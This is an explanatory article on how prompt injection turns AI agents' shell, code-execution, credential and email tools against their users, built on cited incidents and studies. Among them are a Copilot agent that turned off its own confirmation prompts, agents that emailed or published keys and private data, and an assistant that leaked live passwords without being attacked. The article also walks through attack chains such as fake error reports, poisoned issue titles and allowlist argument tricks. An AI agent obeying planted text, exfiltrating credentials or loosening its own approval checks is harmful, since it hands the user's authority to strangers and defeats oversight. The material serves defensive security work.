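# High-risk tools for AI agents: shell access, code execution, credentials and outbound email as targets of prompt injection

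## How planted text becomes an agent's action

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing actions and reading their results until it finishes a task. It acts through tools, which are functions that read, compute or change something outside the model, for example by searching the web, opening a file or sending an email. In a prompt injection attack, someone puts instructions into a web page, an email or a code repository. The agent reads them while working for its user, and they lead it to do something the user never asked for. The harm depends largely on the agent's tools, so security engineers pay particular attention to the shell (which runs commands on a computer), code execution more generally, access to passwords and keys, and outbound email.

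### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The prompt, which is the text the model receives, contains the user's request, standing instructions and a list of the available tools. Software converts the prompt into tokens, integers that each stand for a piece of text, and the model produces more tokens. These form either a final answer or a request for a tool call, for example to list the files in a folder. The host, which is the program around the model, carries out the call because the model can't run anything itself. The host then appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. A single user request can set off hundreds of these rounds.

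Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so anything a tool returned in the third round is still in the model's input in the fortieth, alongside the user's request, unless the host has condensed the prompt to save space. Codex does this when the prompt grows past a limit. The accumulated text is the agent's context, and one run of an agent with one context is a session.

The tools in a session may come from many suppliers. Agents commonly connect to them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that AI developer Anthropic launched to replace the custom connection each new data source used to require (Anthropic, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*). Its maintainers counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main developer kits in July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A developer wraps a service, such as a mail account, in an MCP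 server that offers one or more tools, and a host can connect to several servers at once.

Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The full history stays with the host. This has an awkward side effect. A mail server receives a request to send a message, but no record of where the address in it came from. The tools meet only in the host's context. (The July 2026 version of MCP also abolished "sessions" in a narrower, technical sense, to do with how requests travel between client and server. The agent's context is a separate matter.)

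### One stream of text

Codex labels each item in a prompt with a role, and Bolin lists the roles in decreasing order of priority as system, developer, user and assistant. Agents commonly have another role for tool output, which the model is supposed to treat as information and never as instructions. But the labels reach the model as tokens in the same stream as the text they label, and the model follows them only as far as its training has taught it to.

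In SQL injection, an older attack, a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command, and a malicious visitor types something that the database runs as part of the command. Developers can prevent this by passing the visitor's text to the database separately from the command, so that the database engine never executes it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns against expecting the same remedy for language models. A model has no separate place for data and predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, so David C concludes that prompt injection may never have as complete a remedy.

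In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers to identify role labels from a model's internal activity. The training passages were identical except for their labels, so the classifiers could learn only from the labels' effects. The researchers then relabelled a short conversation about gardening, including passages of a model's own reasoning, entirely as user text. The classifiers still rated the reasoning passages as 85 percent reasoning and 2 percent user text, because the style of the passages affected the model's internal activity more than the label did.

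The same measure of confusion also correlated with how often attacks actually succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where the confusion was lowest to 70 percent where it was highest. Another experiment suggests that the confusion helps cause these failures. Attacks that imitated a model's reasoning succeeded 61 percent of the time, but only 10 percent of the time when the researchers rephrased the imitation and kept its argument.

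The term prompt injection dates from 2022, and early work assumed that the attacker was the person typing. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker leaves text where a model is likely to retrieve it, without touching the victim's system. They named websites, social media posts, code repositories and emails as possible carriers. These are all untrusted content, meaning material that someone other than the user or the system's operator could have written or altered. In their tests on Microsoft's Bing Chat, the attack worked even when human visitors could not see the text on the web page. Greshake and colleagues compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code. They also anticipated attacks on assistants that read email, look up personal data and send it on. They suggested that an attacker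 might only have to state a goal and let the model work out the steps.

At first, prompt injection mostly concerned researchers. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (November 2025) reported that the company had "not yet seen significant adoption" by attackers. That has begun to change. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign, analysed by the security company Barracuda, in which a single email carried a lure for the recipient and hidden instructions for the assistant that summarises the inbox. The instructions could make the assistant present the email as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

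According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories, and look less like direct orders to ignore earlier instructions. Outside researchers reported one such email to OpenAI in 2025, and it worked against ChatGPT half the time in testing.

### Sources, sinks and a confused deputy

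The terms for the two ends of this kind of attack, source and sink, come from program security. A source is a point where outside input enters a program, such as a field in a web form. A sink is a function that does damage if an attacker's input reaches it unchecked, such as one that runs a database command. A vulnerability exists only if untrusted input can flow from a source to a sink without adequate checks. GitHub's *CodeQL zero to hero part 1* stresses that a dangerous function is not a vulnerability in itself, since many such functions have safe uses.

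In March 2026 OpenAI applied the concepts of source and sink to agents. It holds that an attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances. Any point where untrusted content enters an agent's context can serve as a source. Sinks include sending information to a third party, using a tool and following a link. OpenAI has a dedicated check for links.

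Source-to-sink analysis does not carry over exactly to agents. In an ordinary program, the path from source to sink runs through code that somebody wrote, so an analyst can trace it in advance. In an agent, the model puts the path together during the session, and because earlier tool results remain in the context, almost any source can end up connected to any sink that the host makes available.

An attack does not have to contain an instruction. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not stop every attack, since harmful data can still enter a tool call as an argument. For example, if a user asks an assistant to email the organiser of an event, and a false post online gives the attacker's address as the organiser's, the assistant can send the message to the attacker while following only the user's instructions.

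At the sink, an attacker gains the use of someone else's authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gave this problem its name and describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the company gave it permission to write files there, but the directory also held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the records. The request would have failed under the user's own authority. In Hardy's words, the compiler "serves two masters", and it had no way to indicate whose authority to use for which file.

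Hardy also pointed out that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the company gave the compiler the extra right. Similarly, an agent's tool for searching public posts may be harmless for months, then become a way in for attackers when the user connects a mail account.

Tymshare's compiler took a file name from its user and otherwise did its normal job, whereas planted text can give an agent the job itself. David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" for this reason. Engineers can fix a compiler like that, but David C sees no equivalent fix for the model.

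### A planted post and three calls

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025), a census of MCP tools, gives an example of an attack on an assistant that can search posts on a social network, read files on the user's computer and send email. The assistant's host runs tool calls without asking the user first. The attacker can publish posts and has an email address, but has no access to the user's machine, the model or any of the MCP servers. The attacker doesn't need to know what is on the user's disk, because guessing a standard file name is enough.

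The user asks for the latest posts about a security conference. The attacker has already published a post that contains instructions for AI assistants and mentions the conference so that a search will find it.

The model correctly responds to the user by calling the search tool, which works as intended. The host adds the results, including the attacker's post, to the context. The search tool has supplied the source but has caused no harm so far.

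The model's next output is a call to read mcp.json, a configuration file for the host's MCP connections. In the example, the file contains API keys, strings that let anyone who holds them use an account with an online service. The user's question didn't require this file, but the file tool receives only a path, and the host opens the file because the user has the right to read it. Like Hardy's compiler, the assistant is now using rights that the author of the post does not have. The keys are now in the model's context, but the attacker doesn't have them yet.

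The agent then calls the email tool to send the contents of the file to an address from the post. The email tool lets the data leave, and in OpenAI's terms it is the clearest sink of the three. The user sees only the list of posts.

Each tool worked as its maker intended. Zhao and colleagues call them an external ingestion tool, a privacy access tool and a network access tool, and these three classes fit this example better than source and sink alone. The file tool is neither a source nor obviously a sink, because it brings in nothing from the attacker and sends nothing out, but without it the email would have contained no keys.

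The attack does not always succeed. Zhao and colleagues tested nearly the same chain, with a web page in place of the post, on models in use in 2025 and in five hosts, all set to run calls automatically. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaked no data in 75 attempts each, while DeepSeek-R1 leaked data in 45 of 60 attempts and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 53 of 75. The researchers attribute the outcome primarily to the model and report that a given model behaves similarly across hosts. Their figures only partly support this. With the same tools and planted texts, GPT-4.1 leaked data in 9 of 15 attempts inside Codex and in 1 of 15 inside the code editor Cursor. The gap is wide, although the samples are small.

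People who build and defend agents disagree about which part of this sequence was dangerous. Someone who blames the individual tools would treat sending email and reading private files with caution, whatever else the agent can do. Someone who blames the combination would accept any of the three tools alone but object to having them all in one session. A third person could accept all three together and object only to that particular email, because its address came from a stranger's post and its contents from a private file. Anyone impressed by the 75 failed attempts against GPT-5 may blame the weaker models, and think that a resistant model could have all three tools if a person approved its riskier actions.

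## Shell access and code execution

The assistant in the conference example needed three tools to leak a key, but it could have done so with a shell alone. A shell runs text as commands, and coding agents rely on it to install software, run tests and record changes to a project.

### One tool with the reach of many

The file tool in that example accepts a path and returns the contents of one file, so its designers can state the worst that a single call will do. A shell tool also accepts one piece of text, but that text can run any program on the computer with any instructions. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) sorts the effects of a coding agent's tools into reading, writing and executing, and calls executing the broadest. An unrestricted command can reach the network, read secrets, install packages and rewrite a project's version history. It has ambient authority,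 meaning that it has the user's rights because it runs in the user's account, whether or not the task needs them.

A shell also undermines the limits on other tools. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can restrict its web-fetching tool to chosen sites. Anthropic's documentation warns that this restriction doesn't keep the agent off other sites if it also has a shell, because ordinary command-line programs can download pages too. The general reason, according to lecture slides from UT Austin, is that permission rules govern tool calls but not the processes those calls start. The host may receive a single request to run a project's tests, which then start many other programs.

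Code interpreters, which run programs that the model writes in a language such as Python, can do much the same things as a shell. A Python program can open files, contact websites and start other programs unless the environment it runs in blocks these actions. The damage an attacker can do therefore depends heavily on where the code runs.

### On a developer's machine

A hijacked command on a developer's own computer can usually reach whatever the developer can, including saved keys and logins. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes a way onto such machines, which the company calls agentjacking, through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. Websites that use Sentry often include a public key in their code so that visitors' browsers can report errors. Anyone can copy this key and use it to submit a fake error report.

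In Tenet's demonstration, the false error report contained a command formatted to look like Sentry's own advice on fixing the problem. When a developer asked a coding agent to deal with the outstanding errors, the agent fetched the reports over MCP and ran the command in the developer's shell. The command started a software package of the attacker's choosing with the developer's full rights.

Muncaster (2026) reports in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* that Tenet had an 85 percent success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that the agents ran the code even when they were prompted to ignore untrusted data.

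Tenet also found 2,388 organisations whose public keys would accept false reports. Fewer were open to the attack, because it also requires an agent that reads the reports and can run commands. The number of agents the attack worked on is smaller and less clear. Tenet reports more than 100 agents in controlled testing, while SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* (2026) describes assistants at more than 100 companies running Tenet's test code.

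Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June 2026. Sentry declined to fix the underlying problem, calling it "technically not defensible", and added a filter for one string. An attacker can probably get around the filter by rewording the report. Sentry's position is still partly reasonable, because browsers can't report errors without a key that visitors can see, and a false report does no damage until another program acts on it.

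### In a build pipeline

A build pipeline is a set of automated jobs that test and publish a software project, often on temporary machines with nobody watching. The machine an agent runs on may hold little worth stealing, but other jobs in the same pipeline can hold the keys for publishing new versions to every user.

Cline, which makes an open-source coding agent, added an AI agent to its pipeline on 21 December 2025 to sort incoming bug reports. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), any GitHub user could trigger this agent, which had shell access, by opening an issue. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, explains in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026) that the pipeline put the issue's title straight into the prompt. In Khan's tests on a copy of the project, the agent ran a planted command on every attempt.

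The sorting job could read the project's code and write to issues, but it couldn't change the code, and the only secret it held directly was a key for using the model. However, it shared a cache with the job that published Cline's nightly releases. The cache stored files so that jobs didn't have to download them again. An attacker who ran commands in the sorting job could replace files in the cache, and the publishing job would later load and run those files with access to the publishing keys.

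Khan reported this on 1 January 2026 and, after several more attempts to reach the company, published it on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its keys. But it deleted the wrong key for npm, the registry from which developers install Cline's command-line version, and left the exposed one active. On 17 February someone used that key to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent.

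The altered version stayed up for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of 4,000 downloads. Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, The Hacker News (2026) reported. The harm was slight because OpenClaw is a legitimate program and the intruder changed nothing else in the package, but the intruder could have used the same key to deliver malware.

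It is less certain that the intruder came in through an issue title, although the account that LWN relays treats this as fact. Khan found signs of cache tampering in nightly runs that failed between 31 January and 3 February, but calls the sorting agent only the most obvious path. That path was open for seven weeks, whether or not the intruder used it. Cline has since concluded that giving a model a shell in a pipeline that processes untrusted input amounts to giving every GitHub user a shell.

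### In a sealed container

A container is an enclosed environment with its own files. If a code interpreter runs in one with no network connection and no keys, hijacked code can falsify the results of a calculation or destroy the files inside, but it can't send anything out by itself. The code's output still goes back into the agent's context, where it can mislead the model into misusing another tool.

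*GuardFall* (Ben Simon, 2026) reports a test of SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, with its commands run inside a container. A command to delete everything left the files on the user's computer untouched. But both container-based agents in the survey also had a documented local mode, which ran commands directly on the user's computer with no other check.

Many containers and sandboxes are less isolated than a sealed interpreter. In Cursor's *Run Modes*, the sandbox for commands starts with no network access, but the standard setting allows access to a list of sites that developers commonly need, including GitHub and npm. Someone who wants the safety of a sealed interpreter has to check that the sandbox is set to provide that isolation.

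### How lists of permitted commands leak

Agents on a developer's machine often run without a container, and developers soon tire of approving every command. Many hosts therefore keep an allowlist of programs that the agent may run without asking. The usual entries are programs that look harmless, such as those that list files, search them or show a project's history.

Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025) explains how such lists fail. The host checks the program's name against the list. A well-designed host also starts the program directly, without passing the line through a shell, so that an attacker can't use punctuation to attach a second command. But in many agents the host doesn't check the arguments, the words after the program's name that control what it does. Many common programs accept an argument that makes them start another program, write a file or contact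 a website. Planted text only has to get the model to call a permitted program with one of these arguments, and the host will run the command without asking for approval.

The security company Trail of Bits used this method to run its own code in three popular agents, each time with a single prompt. One agent's developers had blocked the best-known dangerous arguments, but the researchers got around this by using one permitted program to write a file and another to execute it. Another agent had no general command tool, only separate tools for jobs such as searching. Its search tool passed the model's search text to a program that treated it as an argument. The researchers typed their prompts directly, but they report that the same prompts work when planted in code comments or repositories.

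The developer can easily fix the search tool by inserting a marker before the search text. Many programs recognise such a marker and treat everything after it as plain data. Allowlists are harder to fix because one program may have hundreds of options, and somebody would have to judge each one. Trail of Bits calls an allowlist without a sandbox "fundamentally flawed".

Rules that allow or forbid commands based on their text can also be bypassed. A user might try to limit downloads to GitHub by requiring commands to begin with a certain program and address. Anthropic calls such patterns "fragile" because they miss commands that reach the same site in another form, such as with an option before the address or through a short link that redirects to GitHub. A rule that forbids a program also fails to catch that program when it is started in a different way, so Anthropic advises users not to treat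 such a rule as a security boundary.

Besides matching command names, Claude Code applies rules that each close a specific gap someone had to notice first. It splits a compound command into its parts and checks each one, and in its manual mode it asks the user about any command it can't fully parse. It also asks when a command moves to another folder and then runs git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, because git can run scripts it finds in the new folder.

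In Ben Simon's survey of eleven open-source agents, ten had an exploitable boundary between agent and shell. Even in those ten, a planted command works only if the model follows it and the host runs commands without human approval or outside its container.

### Harmless commands in a hostile folder

A host could check every word of a command and still misjudge it, because the command's effect also depends on the environment it runs in. *The Agent Security Paradox* by danusminimus (2026) describes a flaw in Cursor involving environment variables, the settings that programs inherit from the shell. Changing these variables first could turn a trusted command into an attack. Cursor learned of the flaw in August 2025 and fixed it in January 2026. It describes its allowlist as "best-effort".

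Files can also lead an agent to run an attacker's code. In August 2026 the software developer Simon Willison wrote about an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on Claude Code running Opus 5. The agent was in auto mode, in which a classifier reviews commands in place of the user. Rehberger led the agent to unpack an archive and then run ordinary code. A file from the archive had the same name as a standard component of the programming language, so the code loaded the attacker's file instead. Rehberger put the success rate at 80 percent. In a few runs, Claude noticed the intrusion and tried to stop the malicious process, but the classifier blocked Claude's attempt to stop it.

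Earlier that month, Anthropic had published a test it commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. That result is compatible with Rehberger's, because the test measured whether planted instructions could take over the agent, and his attack didn't require the model to follow any. Willison also doubts that auto mode could catch a project whose setup notes require a malicious package, since coding agents routinely install packages.

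Planted instructions have succeeded against other recent setups. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an exploit that lets a third-party library's author run code when a user only asks Claude Code or Codex to assess the library's code. It worked with models including Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

### From writing a file to running a command

Hosts often let an agent edit project files without approval because edits are assumed to be safer than commands. But a project folder also contains settings that control other programs and sometimes the agent itself.

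Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* shows how an attacker can turn an agent's permission to edit files into control of a developer's machine. In 2025, the agent mode of Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, could write to any file in a VS Code project without approval. Rehberger, who runs the Embrace The Red blog, planted instructions in a source code file. When the developer asked Copilot about the code, it first added a line to the project's settings that turned off all requests for confirmation. The change took effect immediately, and Copilot then ran a command of Rehberger's choosing without asking the developer.

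Rehberger reported the flaw to Microsoft on 29 June 2025, and at least one other researcher reported it independently. Microsoft fixed it in August. The flaw's entry in the CVE Program's public register of software flaws, *CVE-2025-53773* (2025), includes an assessment from that month that rates the technical impact as "total" and records no exploitation.

The attack could have changed other files instead of the confirmation setting. Embrace The Red points to the file that defines a project's automated tasks and to the list of MCP servers. Developers who use several agents often keep all their configuration files in the same folder, so one agent could loosen the restrictions on another. Cymulate's *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor* reports vulnerabilities of this type in products from several major vendors. It also describes a Windows variant in which some command-line agents search the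 current folder for programs before the trusted system folders, so they run a planted file if it has the right name.

Vendors have responded by protecting particular files. Cursor now protects its own sensitive settings, VS Code's settings folder and the files through which git can run scripts. This stops the known attacks, but, like an allowlist, it depends on someone anticipating every file that another program will act on.

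### Granting permissions agent by agent

Bouras and colleagues start from an attack that no list of dangerous files or commands would catch. A developer asks an agent to repair a login module. An attacker has planted text in the test output, claiming that a signing key has changed and asking the agent to put a new one into an ordinary source file. The new key belongs to the attacker, who can then forge logins. The repair requires changes to source files, so a rule against such changes would stop the legitimate work too.

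The CapScope system divides the work among several agents and gives each one different permissions, called capabilities. Each capability pairs one of three effects (reading, writing or executing) with a scope. For reading and writing, the scope is a folder or file, and the host resolves shortcuts in the path before checking it. For executing, the scope is a set of approved command prefixes, such as the name of the testing program. The host splits compound commands and requires each part to match an approved prefix or be a basic command for reading or navigation.

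The host sets limits on permissions before any agent reads the project. In a separate call, a model receives only the user's request and the names of the project's files, and predicts which permissions the whole task will need. The host checks this prediction and fixes it as the upper limit for the task. When the coordinating agent delegates work to another agent, it proposes permissions for that agent, and the host grants only those that have the same effect as a permission within the limit and no wider scope. The host stores the permissions outside every model's context, where planted text can't alter them, and checks each tool call against the permissions of the agent that made it. In the login example, the agent that runs the tests reads the planted text but has no permission to write, while a second agent can edit source files for the repair.

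Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python projects, each with one bug. They planted instructions in five places: the project's documentation, an instruction file for agents, a skill file (a reusable set of instructions), a comment in the code and the output of the tests. The instructions were to take a plausible but unnecessary action, either running a utility in the project or writing to one of its files. They ran three trials of each combination under each of four permission schemes, for a total of 300 runs, all with the model Qwen3.5-Flash.

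| Permissions | Attacks carried out (of 75 runs) | Repairs completed (of 75 runs) | Mean time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rights for every agent | 47 | 72 | 145 seconds |
| One fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 seconds |
| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 | 68 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 seconds |

The fixed list made almost no difference because it covered familiar hazards, while the planted requests were for ordinary project work. Under CapScope, the model still proposed the attacker's action in 34 of 75 runs, so the low number of successful attacks is mostly due to the host's checks rather than the model's judgement. All three successful attacks came through the instruction file for agents. The researchers attribute such failures to permissions wider than the job required and to planted text that influenced how the coordinating agent divided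 the work.

CapScope only slightly reduced the number of completed repairs. Of its seven failures, two happened because the initial prediction left out a permission that the repair needed, and three were runs that fixed the bug but hit the time limit. The effect on time was larger, partly because agents often repeated requests that the host had refused. A person could have ended some of those loops, but the experiment allowed no human approval.

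The evidence for CapScope is limited to five small repairs and a single model, and larger jobs would make the initial prediction harder. CapScope also doesn't try to keep data confidential. Its basic reading commands can read files outside an agent's permitted folders, and an agent with permission to read one file and write another can copy data between them. CapScope checks how commands begin, so it may still allow the argument tricks that Trail of Bits described.

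Permitted commands can also run unchecked code. A testing program, for example, executes the project's own files. If planted text reached the agent with permission to edit source files, that agent could write the attacker's code into one of them, and the next routine test would run it. Bouras and colleagues therefore still consider a sandbox around the running processes necessary.

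## Credential access

Agents can often access many credentials, meaning passwords, API keys, access tokens and anything else a service accepts as proof of who is making a request. A sandbox on a developer's machine does little to protect an account on another company's servers if the agent inside it can use that account.

An attacker can steal credentials, as in the conference example, where the agent emailed API keys to a stranger. The attacker can then use the keys from any computer, free of the limits the host sets for the agent, until the owner revokes them, which may take months. Sonar's *Your secrets are leaking to AI coding agents* cites a median of 94 days for dealing with a secret leaked in a public repository. The intruder at Cline used a key that the company had failed to revoke.

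An attacker can also have the agent use a credential instead of stealing it. A hijacked agent with a connected mail account can search the inbox on the attacker's behalf without disclosing any password. This gives the attacker less, since the access ends with the session and is limited to what the agent's tools can do. But it is harder to notice, because the mail service receives an ordinary request from a legitimate user, and a filter that scans outgoing text for keys finds nothing.

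### Keys on the user's machine

Heaton (2026) points out in *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* that a coding agent on a laptop has no account of its own, so it can read any keys the user has saved there. Many developers keep keys in a .env file, a plain text file of settings that a program loads as environment variables when it starts. *Claude Code can consume transmit and compromise your env files* (2026) calls it naive to hope that these are only test keys that open nothing valuable, because smaller services often have no test version and developers end up working with the real key.

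An agent needs only a file-reading tool to obtain such a key. Reading the key gives the agent a copy, which may grant permission to delete a database or publish software. Developers tend to regard read-only tools as safe because they can't change anything, but the danger lies in what an attacker can do elsewhere with the file's contents.

Some attackers have used agents only for their ability to read. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* describes malware that ran a prompt through whatever coding agent it found on a developer's machine, asking it to list the files most likely to hold secrets. According to Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, the malware looked for three agents and started each with the setting that turns off approval. The attackers already had a program running on the machine and could have searched the disk themselves, but the agent saved them from guessing where each developer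 kept keys.

An attacker without that foothold needs to plant text that the agent will read and have a way to get the file out. Heaton describes a test by the security company Adversa AI on Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, in a mode that doesn't ask the user for approval. The researchers had the agent read one web page, which contained scrambled instructions and the means to unscramble them. The contents of a file of production keys reached their server 28 seconds later. One model carried out the attack in half of the attempts, and two others refused. Users who leave model selection on automatic don't see which model is running. GitHub declined to treat the finding as a vulnerability.

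Agents also leak credentials when no attacker is involved. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, November 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all of the computer's environment variables and leaked live passwords. The assistant had repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions, and the leaks included production passwords and tokens for a personnel system. Udinmwen links the case to agents' lack of institutional memory, which leads them to ignore past warnings. A filter for hostile instructions would not have prevented the leaks, because the assistant received no such instructions.

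Approval prompts can lead to leaked credentials. When a developer approves a command in Claude Code and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves the command in a settings file, including any password it contains. Some developers then publish that file with their project. *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 credentials exposed in this and related ways across 1,994 public GitHub repositories.

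Reed (2026) reports in *SecBlog Weekly 011* that Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of the settings file, about 1 percent of which contained a real secret. The other secrets came from older versions of files, shared settings and saved transcripts of agent sessions. More than a third of the secrets give direct access to a database. Apiiro judged whether each secret was real from its format and an AI review. It didn't test any of them, but one organisation confirmed that its key still worked.

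### Authority the task doesn't need

Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, distinguishes two reasons why an agent can do more than its job requires. The first is ambient authority, which any tool, not only a shell, can inherit from its environment. For example, an agent reviewing a stranger's code in a container that holds AWS keys can open the owner's stored files. The second is a mismatch between capability and intent, where a tool is too powerful for its purpose, such as a shell meant only for running tests. The two need separate fixes because a narrower tool may still inherit the keys, and removing the keys may still leave the agent with a shell.

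Goel describes an agent as A = (M, T, E, P), where M is the model, T the set of tools, E the environment in which the tools run and P the authority available to the agent. Risk arises when P exceeds what the task requires and spreads through tool calls, especially if untrusted content influences them.

In Goel's coding-agent scenario, the agent needs a shell to search a repository and run its tests. Nobody has restricted its container, which also has API keys in environment variables, access to internal services and permission to write to shared files. An attacker plants text in the project's README recommending certain commands as part of the analysis. The agent runs the commands, which inherit the keys and send them to the attacker in a web request.

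An agent in a well-sealed container may also be able to start build pipeline jobs that run elsewhere with production credentials. Goel calls this privilege amplification. The agent can write a script and have the pipeline run it with rights that the agent lacks, or read a token that a failed job has printed in its log. Cline's shared cache created a similar indirect route to credentials.

In Goel's last scenario, an assistant serves a whole company using the company's own credentials. An employee with no right to see a repository can ask the assistant to fetch it, and so can anyone who has taken over that employee's account. Ahmed (2026), in *AI Workflow Flaw Could Let Attackers Access Sensitive Data by Simply Asking*, reports a weakness of this type that Noma Labs calls Workflow Identity Hijacking. The attacker simply sends a request to a workflow that has more access than they do, without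 any prompt injection. Many companies have the opposite arrangement without having planned it. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it*, reports that agents built by staff inside customer databases and project trackers often run on an employee's credentials.

Goel also ran a small experiment on an agent that used GPT-5.1 and had five tools, including a shell and web requests. In one scenario the environment contained secrets, and the agent leaked them in all ten runs. After Goel removed the secrets, the agent leaked nothing in ten more runs and still completed every task, though it took about 23 seconds longer. In another scenario Goel planted instructions in the repository's files and tried to filter them out. The filter only reduced leaks from nine runs in ten to five in ten, and it added more than 50 minutes because the agent kept retrying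 around the filtered content.

The comparison is a little unfair to the filter, since an agent can't leak a key it doesn't have. More usefully, the tasks still succeeded without the keys, which means the agent didn't need them. Removing unused keys is probably the easiest protection available, but it doesn't help an agent that has to log in somewhere to do its job.

### One token for public and private code

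An agent that acts on a user's behalf usually gets a delegated token, a string issued by the service, so the user doesn't have to share a password. The token's scopes define what the agent may do, such as read code or write comments. Narrower scopes give more protection, but a broad token is convenient because the next task doesn't require a new one.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) showed that planted text can make an agent with a broad access token leak private data. The agent worked on a user's GitHub account through GitHub's official MCP server. The user had one public repository and several private ones. Anyone can file an issue on a public repository, so the researchers filed one that contained instructions for agents. When the user asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues, it read the planted one, fetched information from the private repositories and put it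 into a pull request (a proposed code change) in the public repository. Anyone could then read the names of the private projects, the user's salary and their plan to move to South America.

The attacker never obtained the token and didn't need to, because the agent used it to read and then publish the data, and the user's account had permission to do both. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* stresses that the demonstration exploited no bug in the server, and Invariant Labs concludes that GitHub couldn't fix the problem by changing the server alone. Claude Desktop, which ran the agent, asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs observes that many users choose to allow calls permanently and stop watching them.

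Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* considers developers exposed if the same token gives access to both their public and private repositories. If the token had been limited to the public repository, the agent would have had no private data to publish. In August 2025, GitHub added a different safeguard that scans MCP calls involving public repositories for keys and other secrets (GitHub, 2025). The scan blocks a common form of theft, but it would probably have missed most of this leak because information such as a salary doesn't look like a key.

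### Browsers that are already logged in

When a user logs in to a website, the browser stores a token and sends it with every later request, so the user doesn't have to enter the password again. An agent working in the browser can use every account the user is logged in to. These tokens rarely have narrow scopes, because sites issue them for a person who is entitled to do everything the account allows.

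Browsers have long enforced the same-origin policy, which prevents a page on one site from reading the user's data on another. An agent can bypass this policy by reading one site and then acting on another. The University of Washington paper *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* concludes, from experiments in early 2026, that in several agentic browsers the separation between sites is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. The researchers stole data across sites through OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. They also found the conditions for the same attack in other agentic browsers, including Claude for Chrome, if an injection succeeded.

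Claude for Chrome was the target of a simpler attack in July 2026. The extension has nine built-in tasks, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that three of them read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. A click on a specific element of the claude.ai website starts a task, but the extension doesn't check that a person made the click. The security company Manifold Security showed that any other extension able to run a script on that site can forge that click. By default, the user must approve the task before the agent reads anything. If the user has turned on "Act without asking", the agent proceeds without approval, and Manifold raises its severity rating from 7.7 to 9.6 out of 10.

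Manifold reported the flaw in May, and it was still present in the version available on 14 July. The attack works with any model the extension offers, because the fault is in the extension. Manifold classifies it as indirect prompt injection, but the attacker plants no text and can only pick from Anthropic's own prompts, so it is closer to Hardy's confused-deputy compiler. The attack also only uses the agent's access in place. The forged click makes the agent read the mail, but the attacker would still need another way to receive the contents.

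Browser agents can also hand over credentials. The Next Web's *“BioShocking” tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords* describes how the security company LayerX built a web page as a puzzle game that rewarded wrong answers. Once an agent was playing along, the next level required it to fetch a "code", which was a set of login details in the user's GitHub repository at work. All six agents that LayerX tried, including Atlas and Claude for Chrome, passed the details to the attacker and reported success. LayerX used a harmless text file for the test. OpenAI fixed the flaw. LayerX says that Anthropic's attempted fix didn't work, and Perplexity closed the report on its browser, Comet, without acting.

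### What people report about one agent

Demonstrations by security companies show which attacks are possible but reveal little about which weaknesses turn up in ordinary use. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) studied reports about OpenClaw, the agent that the Cline intruder installed on other people's machines. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that users run themselves, often with access to their files, a shell and their messaging accounts.

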